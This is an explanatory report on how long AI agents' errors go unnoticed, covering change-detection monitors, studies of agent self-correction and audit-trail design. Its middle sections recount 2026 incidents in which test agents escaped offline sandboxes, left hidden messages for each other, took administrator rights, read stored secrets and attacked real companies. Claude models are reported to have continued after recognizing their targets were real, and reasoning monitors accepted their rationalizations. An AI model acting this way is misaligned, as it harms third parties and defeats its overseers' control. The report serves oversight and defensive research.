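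| Monitor, at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Decision trees, scoring each token separately | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network, alarm on the latest score | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm and caught under a third of onsets. Those delays are about as long as the average hallucinated passage, so the false statement would often be complete before the alarm. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

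Some of those misses were probably alarms that came too early. Itkin counts an onset as missed if the monitor fires before it, and a typical text has about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is enough to cause misses in many texts. When Itkin halved the rate of false alarms, the CUSUM version caught more onsets (32%), which fits this explanation. An operator who could dismiss a false alarm and let the monitor continue might catch more.

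Itkin attributes most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens to lost information. The network condenses 33 measurements into one score, which supplies only 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5. With 0.78, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the network's successive scores are strongly correlated, while the formula treats them as independent. The standard correction for correlation does not help, because it predicts a delay of 126 tokens.

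Itkin's attempts to close the gap had little effect. Rescaling the scores cannot change how much evidence they contain, and reshaping them increased it by only 12%. On some of the texts, Itkin also had the model generate its answer five more times and measured how much the versions contradicted each other. This added information but did not make the alarms come sooner. Much of the 3.5 apparently comes from measurements becoming more scattered after onset, while a running total mainly detects a shift in their average.

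The floor of 1.3 tokens is approximate. A different method of estimating D raised the floor to 1.6 tokens. The formula is exact only for very large values of γ, and 100 is small by that standard. The measurements are also correlated, so the true floor is probably higher than 1.3 tokens.

### Warnings from inside the model

A monitor may be able to raise an alarm before an error becomes visible if it reads the model's *activations*, the internal numbers the model computes while producing text. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of three open models to predict when a response would fall into a repetitive loop. They set the thresholds to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began in two of the models, and after it began in the third.

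These early alarms are consistent with the lower bound, because a monitor that reads activations has an earlier onset to detect if they change before the text does. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents, whose activations predicted failure before their behavior was as good a predictor. But building such a monitor requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

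De Negri and colleagues also show why common accuracy measures are a poor guide to detection speed. Every looping response ran to the length limit, so a rule that flagged all responses reaching that limit scored almost perfectly at separating looping responses from healthy ones, even though it could never have caught a loop in time to stop it.

### Sequential tests for agents

Checking an agent after every step gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this on systems in which one AI model grades another. A rolling statistical test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A close relative of CUSUM cut those rates to 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight shift toward lenient grading in only 8% and 40% of trials.

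*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to agents' runs. After each step, a separate model scores how well the run is going. The method calculates how much more likely the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that raising an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever stopping a successful run at or below α, however long the run lasts. For α = 5%, the ratio must reach 20.

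That guarantee requires the true ratio, which an operator can only estimate from past runs. *E-valuator* therefore also offers a threshold based on a sample of past runs, which is more sensitive but has a somewhat weaker guarantee. It controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than simpler thresholds across six datasets and three agents. But the test assesses whether a whole run looks like a failure, not when it went wrong, so its results are of little use for estimating latency from onset.

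Making a monitor raise more alarms doesn't necessarily make it better at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that judged an agent's steps caught 52.6% of safety violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. With three steps of context, it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%. A different monitor, which modeled how runs move toward a violation, caught over 90% of violations and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of safe runs.

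### Where agents break the assumptions

All these methods need a stable baseline of normal work, which agents often don't provide. Dubey calibrated a CUSUM-based monitor on healthy runs of one model and applied it to another model doing matched tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked them correctly 88.5% of the time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that old guarantees about false alarms may have to be suspended and rebuilt after such a change. An operator who switches models therefore needs to recalibrate the monitor on healthy runs of the new model before relying on its alarms.

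The theory also assumes an abrupt change, but agents can deteriorate gradually. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 100-turn tasks that required tracking changing quantities, such as warehouse stock. When the models could see the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. Their answers remained largely coherent, and CUSUM and four other detectors gave no reliable early warning. The main version of the detectors averaged over 20 turns, so its first reading came after most of the drop in accuracy. Dubey's monitors also missed slow drift, though they caught most abrupt changes of goal.

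Many runs end before a monitor can accumulate evidence. Dubey also tested the monitors on 771 failed runs from another project, 61% of which ended within three steps of onset. Neither of the two main monitors detected any failures in those short runs. In the 7% of runs that lasted at least nine steps after onset, the monitor that accumulated evidence caught 51% of failures, and one that checked each step separately caught 17%.

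Dependence between steps is less of a problem in principle. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions of the bound for dependent observations, in which D becomes the average *new* evidence per observation. But an agent can take many steps that add almost no new evidence. In the "Alex Turner" run, the 81 turns of waiting gave a monitor little more evidence than the first few alone.

Some errors leave no trace in what the monitor observes, so D is zero and no threshold can catch them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate will detect no change. Dubey concludes that detecting a wrong but well-formed number requires an external reference, because the agent's behavior alone does not reveal the error.

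Often the most effective way to detect errors quickly without adding false alarms is to monitor a different signal. Dubey wrote checks that recomputed an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. They caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms. If normal work never fails a check, a single failed check is conclusive, so the monitor can raise an alarm without waiting for more evidence.

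Such checks catch only errors that someone has anticipated. In the invoice case, the ledger software already returned the supplier's usual currency after each booking. A rule that compared that currency with the booked one would have caught the first wrong entry, but it would also have raised a false alarm whenever the wholesaler actually billed in Danish kroner.

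## How long agents' errors have gone unnoticed

When an agent corrects its own error, it usually does so within a few steps. Errors that last longer tend to remain until the run ends, and some have then gone unnoticed for months. Researchers studied the first few steps by identifying when errors occurred in recorded runs. Evidence of longer delays comes from incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, after their agents had reached other organizations' systems.

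### From the first wrong step to the final answer

In the 88 failed runs from Wang and colleagues that also had human labels, errors began a median of 18% of the way through the run, which would be step 6 of 33, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. They cite a similar result from Zhao and colleagues' *Failure as a Process* (2026), in which 1,794 runs of coding agents typically showed an early first error and much later symptoms.

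The second figure partly follows from the first. Wang and colleagues place the symptom at the step where the agents deliver the failing output as final, or where the run stops, so an error that begins early and reaches the final answer will always have a long latency. The distances are also heavily skewed, with a median of 5.5 steps, a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. The median was higher for misread observations than for fabricated facts (8.5 steps against five), though only ten runs began with a misreading.

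The agents could often have caught the error sooner. In 68 runs (72% of the total), there was evidence against the error, and in 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In 19 of those 60, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error began, so an agent that used it might have avoided the error.

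Flagging deviations did not help much. Of the 29 runs with a flag, the agent that had erred or its coordinator raised it in 17, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but removed part of the wrong state in four. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents soon repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

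The finding that no response removed all of the wrong state is weaker than it sounds, because the study could hardly have found a successful correction. For each failed run, Wang and colleagues recorded an error whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any error that the agents had fully corrected.

The run in which the account was renamed "Alex Turner" is separate from the 95. According to Wang and colleagues, two of the agent's observations contained the evidence of its mistake, but neither led to a flag or a response. The detection latency within that run is therefore undefined, except that it exceeded the 81 turns of waiting.

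Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated the 95 runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. In a loose check against human annotations, Claude placed the error's onset within one step of the annotators' decisive step in 59% of the runs that had one. The tasks were also harmless, since the agents answered questions or wrote programs in closed test environments. The agents delivered something wrong in 72 runs and gave no answer in the other 23. A user would notice a missing answer but may not notice a wrong one, in which case the error remains undetected after the run ends.

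### Errors that agents correct and errors that last

Duan and colleagues included successful runs, which makes their results more favorable. On desktop tasks, agents corrected 55% of their errors without help, in a median of two steps. Recognition typically took about one step. Correction times varied more, and the slowest corrections came 78 steps after the error began on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. Three researchers checked every annotation, so these labels are more reliable than those for Wang and colleagues' runs.

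Agents are much less likely to correct an error once it has lasted more than a few steps. On desktop tasks, agents corrected 55% of errors and made at least half of those corrections within two steps, so at least 27% of all errors were gone by then. They corrected 38% or less of the errors that lasted longer. On web tasks, where agents corrected 33% of errors in a median of three steps, the same calculation gives 20% or less for errors that lasted more than three steps. Part of this drop may come from errors that began near the end of a recording and left the agent little time to correct them.

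Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46% of its errors on desktop tasks, Kimi K2.5 corrected 61%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66%. On the tasks they shared, each model took a median of two steps to correct an error. All three models are now old. If newer models correct more of their errors but no faster, they will leave fewer for others to find, and the remaining errors will be ones the models failed to notice quickly.

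After correcting one error in a run, agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of a different type. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they had corrected every error, 21% when they had corrected none and 18% when they had corrected only some. These are correlations, and easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to correct.

Early errors last longest when each step builds on the one before. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks such as keeping several account balances or following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. In the longer runs, the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. On the hidden-chain task, seven of the nine models always succeeded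 with two links, but with 16 links none succeeded more than a third of the time.

The structure of these tasks makes errors persist, because one wrong balance spoils every later calculation that uses it. The models were also old and mostly small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the percentages can't be applied to current agents. Mittal's explanation for late detection is more likely to apply to them. No intermediate step looks unusual on its own, so a monitor that only checks whether the task succeeded cannot warn anyone until the task has failed.

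Studies of recorded runs cannot measure a latency longer than the run, so dated incidents are the main evidence for what happens after that.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from agents running an unreleased research model, and some came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings, but the account is OpenAI's own.

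| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write a file to an internal server that exists to distribute software packages. This is the first known case. |
| May 12 | An agent uses the server to leave a message for other agents. Others soon find such messages and add their own. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
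| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity makes the server unavailable. On July 5, responders find signs of a compromise, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server starts on July 6. |
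| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
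| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

Depending on the choice of onset and endpoint, the latency was anything from about a day to three months:

| Onset | Endpoint | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| First file on the server, April 20 | Alert of July 19 | 90 days |
| First internet access through the server, May 26 | Alert of June 27 | About 32 days |
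| First internet access through the server, May 26 | Alert of July 19 | 54 days |
| Administrator rights, June 26 | Alert of June 27 | Under 28 hours |
| Administrator rights, June 26 | Responders open a security incident, July 5 | 9 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | About 5 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | Alert of July 19 | 8 days 7 hours |
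| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, July 20 | About 9 days |

The nine days in the last row best describe Hugging Face's exposure, because only OpenAI could stop the agents and it did not know they were involved until July 20. The 54 days better reflect OpenAI's own controls, since the isolation from the internet had already failed in May. By a looser definition of detection, OpenAI detected that failure almost at once, because a team saw it happen around May 26. No security response followed until the alert a month later.

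The June 27 alert was prompt and accurate. Responders correctly traced it to the hacking test and understood that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff judged that the run could continue. The intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Stopping one run might not have prevented it, since the agents later found a different way out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

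OpenAI responded more forcefully on July 5, but it treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt server started, and their reasons for looking outside had not changed. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Rebuilding the server left those tasks in the test, much as the new plans in Wang and colleagues' runs left the wrong belief in place.

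In the five and a half hours between the alert of July 19 and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gave themselves a new administrator account. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version.

### Anthropic's searches of old test runs

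OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by July 24 the company had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude had gained access to a real organization's systems during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew that the machines had an internet connection.

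That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The company then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

In a separate error on July 18, during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on random web pages, the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness account about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists such form submissions among four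 kinds of unintended action and rates them as much less severe than the hacking incidents.

| Error | Onset | Anthropic found it | Latency | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | By September 9 |
| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April 2026 | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks | From July 27 |
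| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | October 7 |

Almost all of this latency came after the runs ended. The intrusions took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, but the affected organizations did not know about the damage for months afterward, so they could not repair it. None of the three organizations in the July report had noticed anything, although the agents had downloaded user data in bulk from one of them and deleted records.

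The January incident stayed undiscovered for longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant gives for espionage, even though spies take care to hide their traces. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, and these delays happened because nobody was looking.

The July report also describes a much shorter delay. In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An hour was too long because other people's computers installed the package automatically, though it would be an excellent detection latency in most incidents.

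PyPI detected the package after about an hour and removed it, but Anthropic did not learn from the removal that its model had published the package. Anthropic, the only party that could connect the package to the database intrusion, did not detect the error until July 24.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip that its Claude model had sent to Philadelphia police, and another nine days to tell them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had almost no effect because the police system marked it as spam, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that nobody passed it on for investigation. The spam filter kept a detective from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the most likely way for the police to discover that it was false.

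Anthropic began its July search five days after the tip. The search covered only cybersecurity tests, so another kind of error went unnoticed in the logs for two more months.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed its security incident three days before OpenAI's alert, and PyPI reacted to the malicious package before Anthropic knew about it. In both cases, outsiders noticed the effects of the agents' actions before the operators did, although only the operators had records of the runs that produced them.

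OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the two sides of the incident on July 20 by comparing findings. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. OpenAI might have made the connection three days sooner if its July 17 inquiry had covered its agents' activity as well as the safety of its data.

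In the incidents that Anthropic found in July, the agents were often the first to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and in each it eventually recognized that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic learned of that run only from the July search, so the agent's decision to stop did not lead to earlier detection.

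Anthropic later tested how much these decisions depended on the evidence. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent to stop its own errors, even when the agent has described the problem in its reasoning.

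### Evidence on file and alerts without effect

In all these cases, the operator had recorded the relevant evidence long before anyone understood it. Three months after the event, OpenAI could still date the agents' first file to the minute. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. In Wang and colleagues' runs, too, evidence against the error was usually present but rarely used.

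Errors went unnoticed partly because nobody had read most of the records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. These percentages are illustrative because Anthropic did not give its sample sizes, and a reviewer would also have had to recognize the problem.

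Alerts failed for a different reason. Security tools flag activity that resembles an attack, and a hacking test consists of such activity. In terms of quickest change detection, observations before and after an error begins look much the same, so each one provides little evidence. The June 27 alert concerned agents probing machines on the internal network, which on-call staff could reasonably regard as the purpose of the test. Because the test was supposed to be offline, contact with an outside address would have been far stronger evidence of an error.

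The people who first learned of the agents' messages also knew things that others did not. One OpenAI team had seen the messages in May, and the responders of June 27 knew about them too. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the messages, or why they mattered, when they dealt with the compromised server in early July. Each group therefore judged a small part of a problem that had been growing for weeks. By the definition of recognition used here, the first two groups may not have been able to recognize the error, because each saw one oddity in a test rather than a series of them.

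People can also dismiss a correct alert because earlier ones were wrong. Anthropic found this in a related area, the automated checks on its training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Better monitors would have caught some of these errors, but not all. OpenAI's coding product can have a second model review risky tool calls before they run, but nobody had switched this reviewer on for the tests. When OpenAI later applied it to a set of runs from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Anthropic ran newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on records of its own incidents. They missed the malicious package because they too accepted Claude's argument that the internet was simulated. This resembles the fail-plausible faults that Wu describes,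 in which a convincing account hides the error.

### Which errors become public

Published incidents are a poor sample of agents' errors because someone has to notice the error, trace it to an agent and decide to disclose it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of their tests and have staff who can search them. A small company whose agent made a similar mistake might have no transcript to search. It would also have little reason to publish an error that never left the company, such as the wrong-currency entries in the invoice case.

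Discoveries also come in clusters. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face. In July and August, that search uncovered Anthropic's own incidents from January and April, which might still be unknown if the OpenAI incident hadn't happened. The number of incidents reported in a given month therefore partly reflects how hard people were looking.

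All these incidents also come from tests, and the agents in the hacking cases ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. Such severe errors are therefore probably more common in these tests than in ordinary use. The effect on how long errors go unnoticed is less clear. The owner of a test run at least intends to study the results, whereas nobody may ever reread the log of a routine business task.

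Anthropic's wide search is unusual because it gives some idea of how many incidents remain undetected. It found all four known hacking incidents again and no others of similar severity. But four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, if it catches or misses each one independently.

Anthropic's known detection latencies fell from at least six months for the January error to about three or four months for the April one and 72 days for the false tip in July. Closer monitoring may explain some of this, but the same trend would appear even if nothing had improved, because recent errors have had less time to go unnoticed. As of early December 2026, the record could include January errors that took up to eleven months to find, but only those October errors that were found within about two months.

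## What an audit trail must record

OpenAI and Anthropic could date their agents' errors months later because they had kept detailed records of the runs. An audit trail usually has one entry for each action an agent takes. The trail's value depends on what each entry contains, because an investigator can rarely reconstruct a fact that nobody recorded at the time.

### The fields of an entry

Suppose one of the 64 wrong entries in the invoice case was for an invoice that a clerk had already entered correctly, in Swedish kronor. On Monday at 14:20, the agent changed the currency to Danish kroner. A complete log entry for that change might look like this:

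| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did it happen, and in what order? | Monday 14:20:07, action 212 of this run |
| Agent and versions | Which system acted? | Invoice agent; versions of the model, harness and instructions |
| Action and arguments | What did it try to do? | Update invoice 7731, set currency to DKK |
| What the agent had read | What did it base this on? | The supplier's invoice, marked "40,000 kr", with a hash of the file |
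| Authority or approval | Who allowed it? | Standing permission to edit invoices, granted by the head of accounts; no separate approval |
| Value before and after | What changed? | 40,000 SEK became 40,000 DKK |
| Target system's response | Did it take effect? | Ledger accepted the change; supplier's usual currency is SEK |

The accountant can restore the old value from this entry alone. She can also see that nobody approved the change, that the invoice showed only "kr", and that the ledger's response contradicted the agent.

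An inadequate entry would be "14:20, invoice agent, update invoice, success". From this, an investigator could conclude that the agent tried to change some invoice at 14:20 on some day, but not which invoice it was or what a clerk had entered. "Success" might mean that the ledger accepted the change or only that the tool call returned without an error. To find the damage, the investigator would have to compare the ledger with the original invoices one by one.

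The entry must record some details because they may change before anyone investigates. The firm may replace the model or rewrite its instructions, and a supplier may update a web page the agent relied on. The invoice file may also change, so the entry includes a *hash* of it, a short code computed from the file's contents. A different version of the file would have a different hash. The firm also has to keep a copy of the invoice, because the invoice cannot be recovered from the hash.

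If the ledger does not reply, the entry should record that too, so the accountant knows to check whether the change was made before the connection failed.

Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes a reusable logging component that records both what an agent did and why. However, the sample code, which is only a sketch, stores just the time, session, function name and call phase, plus an error message if the call fails. A developer who copied it would get something close to the inadequate entry above.

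An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the harness should write every record and store it where the agent cannot change it.

### What existing logs leave out

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks how many of these fields appear in three public collections of agent runs. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails and other content can hijack an agent. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless but together cause harm, and R-Judge contains safe and unsafe runs.

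| Share of runs that record it | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Timestamp | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |

These gaps limit which rules anyone can check. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the runs through a monitor with rules such as "an irreversible action requires an earlier approval". Because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, every irreversible action broke that rule. The monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve moving money.

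Adding one field allowed a narrower rule that flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. This rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70%. Although that comparison included only 25 harmless runs, in 700 runs pooled across models the narrower rule removed 75 false flags and added none.

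Rules about elapsed time were impossible to check because the logs showed only the order of events. One such rule allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. A log without times cannot be used to distinguish an export 12 hours after consent, which complies, from one 48 hours after, which does not. The researchers had to write their own logs with timestamps to test these rules.

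Better logging would not recover the missing approvals, because each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, who never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires agents to obtain confirmation before changing data. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. An approval field is useful only if the workflow gives someone a chance to approve or refuse.

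These are benchmark recordings, so they do not show what companies keep in practice. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event and note that the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. Most match entries in the table for invoice 7731. One of the additions, *trust domain*, shows how far the source of a piece of information can be trusted.

The harness itself has to establish where the text an agent reads came from. In another test, the researchers planted a line of text that made an attacker's account look like a known payee. The line defeated the payee check in 94% of the runs that the monitor had previously flagged. The attack stopped working when the check accepted a payee only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had actually made. A log should therefore link everything the agent read to the tool call that returned it.

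### Five conditions for an audit

An investigator may need more than a complete entry for one action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes five conditions that the whole record must meet. The examples show how each condition could fail in the invoice case.

| Condition | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows an update but not which invoice the agent changed. |
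| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the ledger rejected. |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Changes to a clerk's entry require approval, but the log has no approval field. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the invoice agent but not the purchasing agent that gave it the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace. |

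Each condition has its own measures. The measures for action recoverability are coverage, which is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, which is the share of required fields that the log retains for each action. A log that contains every action but only two of the five required fields for each has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity.

A rule check has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, the rule is undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. For example, if the entries don't record approvals, the accountant cannot determine from the log whether someone approved the change to invoice 7731, even with ten million entries.

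Lifecycle coverage is hard to measure because a step missing from the log may never have happened, or nobody may have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase. If a log shows the start of an approval request but no end, the investigator at least knows that something is missing.

The framework also measures the time between a violation and the decision that one occurred, but a system with a long delay can still be auditable. A firm could meet all five conditions and still take months to find an error if nobody reads the log.

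Aegis, a program that inspects tool calls before they run, provides evidence that such records are practical. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. It recorded each call's arguments, result and time, and whether the call was allowed or blocked, but only part of the chain of responsibility behind the call. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly blocked or held 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

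Nian and colleagues also tested what investigators can recover without logs, using hidden statistical signals in each agent's text. With all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed 21% to 24% of the output to the right agent, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method cannot check rules or repair altered records. The team developed all the tools behind these results and has not yet fully audited a working system.

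### Recording what moves inside the harness

Many logs record only tool calls, but an error can begin before the agent calls a tool. Suppose the accountant had told the agent on Monday morning that "kr" from this supplier means Swedish kronor, but as the run grew longer, the harness had replaced the early messages with a summary that left out her instruction. A tool log would record the wrong bookings but not the loss of the instruction.

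Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose a record for every transfer of information within the harness and between the harness and its surroundings. They identify eight kinds:

| Transfer | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output enters the model's input | Source, trust level, hash and originating call |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Hash of each item; which rules the software enforces |
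| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | User instructions kept or dropped; link to the full text |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | Source, writer, authority and result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | Original entries and any that the new one replaces |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, time, approval and how often the agent has used it |
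| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which copies it restored; effects that had already occurred |
| Delegation | An agent gives work to another agent | Task, permissions and returned result |

It is especially important to record compaction, the summarizing of an agent's earlier context, because summarizing programs kept an average of 17% of users' constraints in a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite. For payments, it is also important to count how many times each approval is used, because an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can execute one approval several times.

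Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 120 healthy runs and 120 runs with planted faults, including dropped instructions, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks:

| Record | Faulty runs caught | Healthy runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing of agent events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checks by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
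| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed rules missed instructions lost through paraphrasing, because detecting those losses takes a language model. The test favored the new design because the planted faults were the kinds the transfer records were built to expose. Real faults will be more varied, and the researchers have not tested the design on live workloads. The tool log's poor result is still informative, because many of the planted faults involved steps that such a log does not record.

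### How a hash chain exposes changes

Even a detailed log is of little use if someone can quietly rewrite it. The most common protection is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here recordᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and H is a *hash function* such as SHA-256. The same input always produces the same hash, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is practically impossible.

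A toy version shows how the chain works. Let each record be an amount in euros, start with h₀ = 0, and calculate each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the amount and keeping the last three digits. This function would be useless for security, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. Someone then changes the second amount from 520 to 360:

| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the edit | Recalculated hash |
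|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 520 | 292 | 360 | 132 |
| 3 | 367 | 419 | 367 | 459 |

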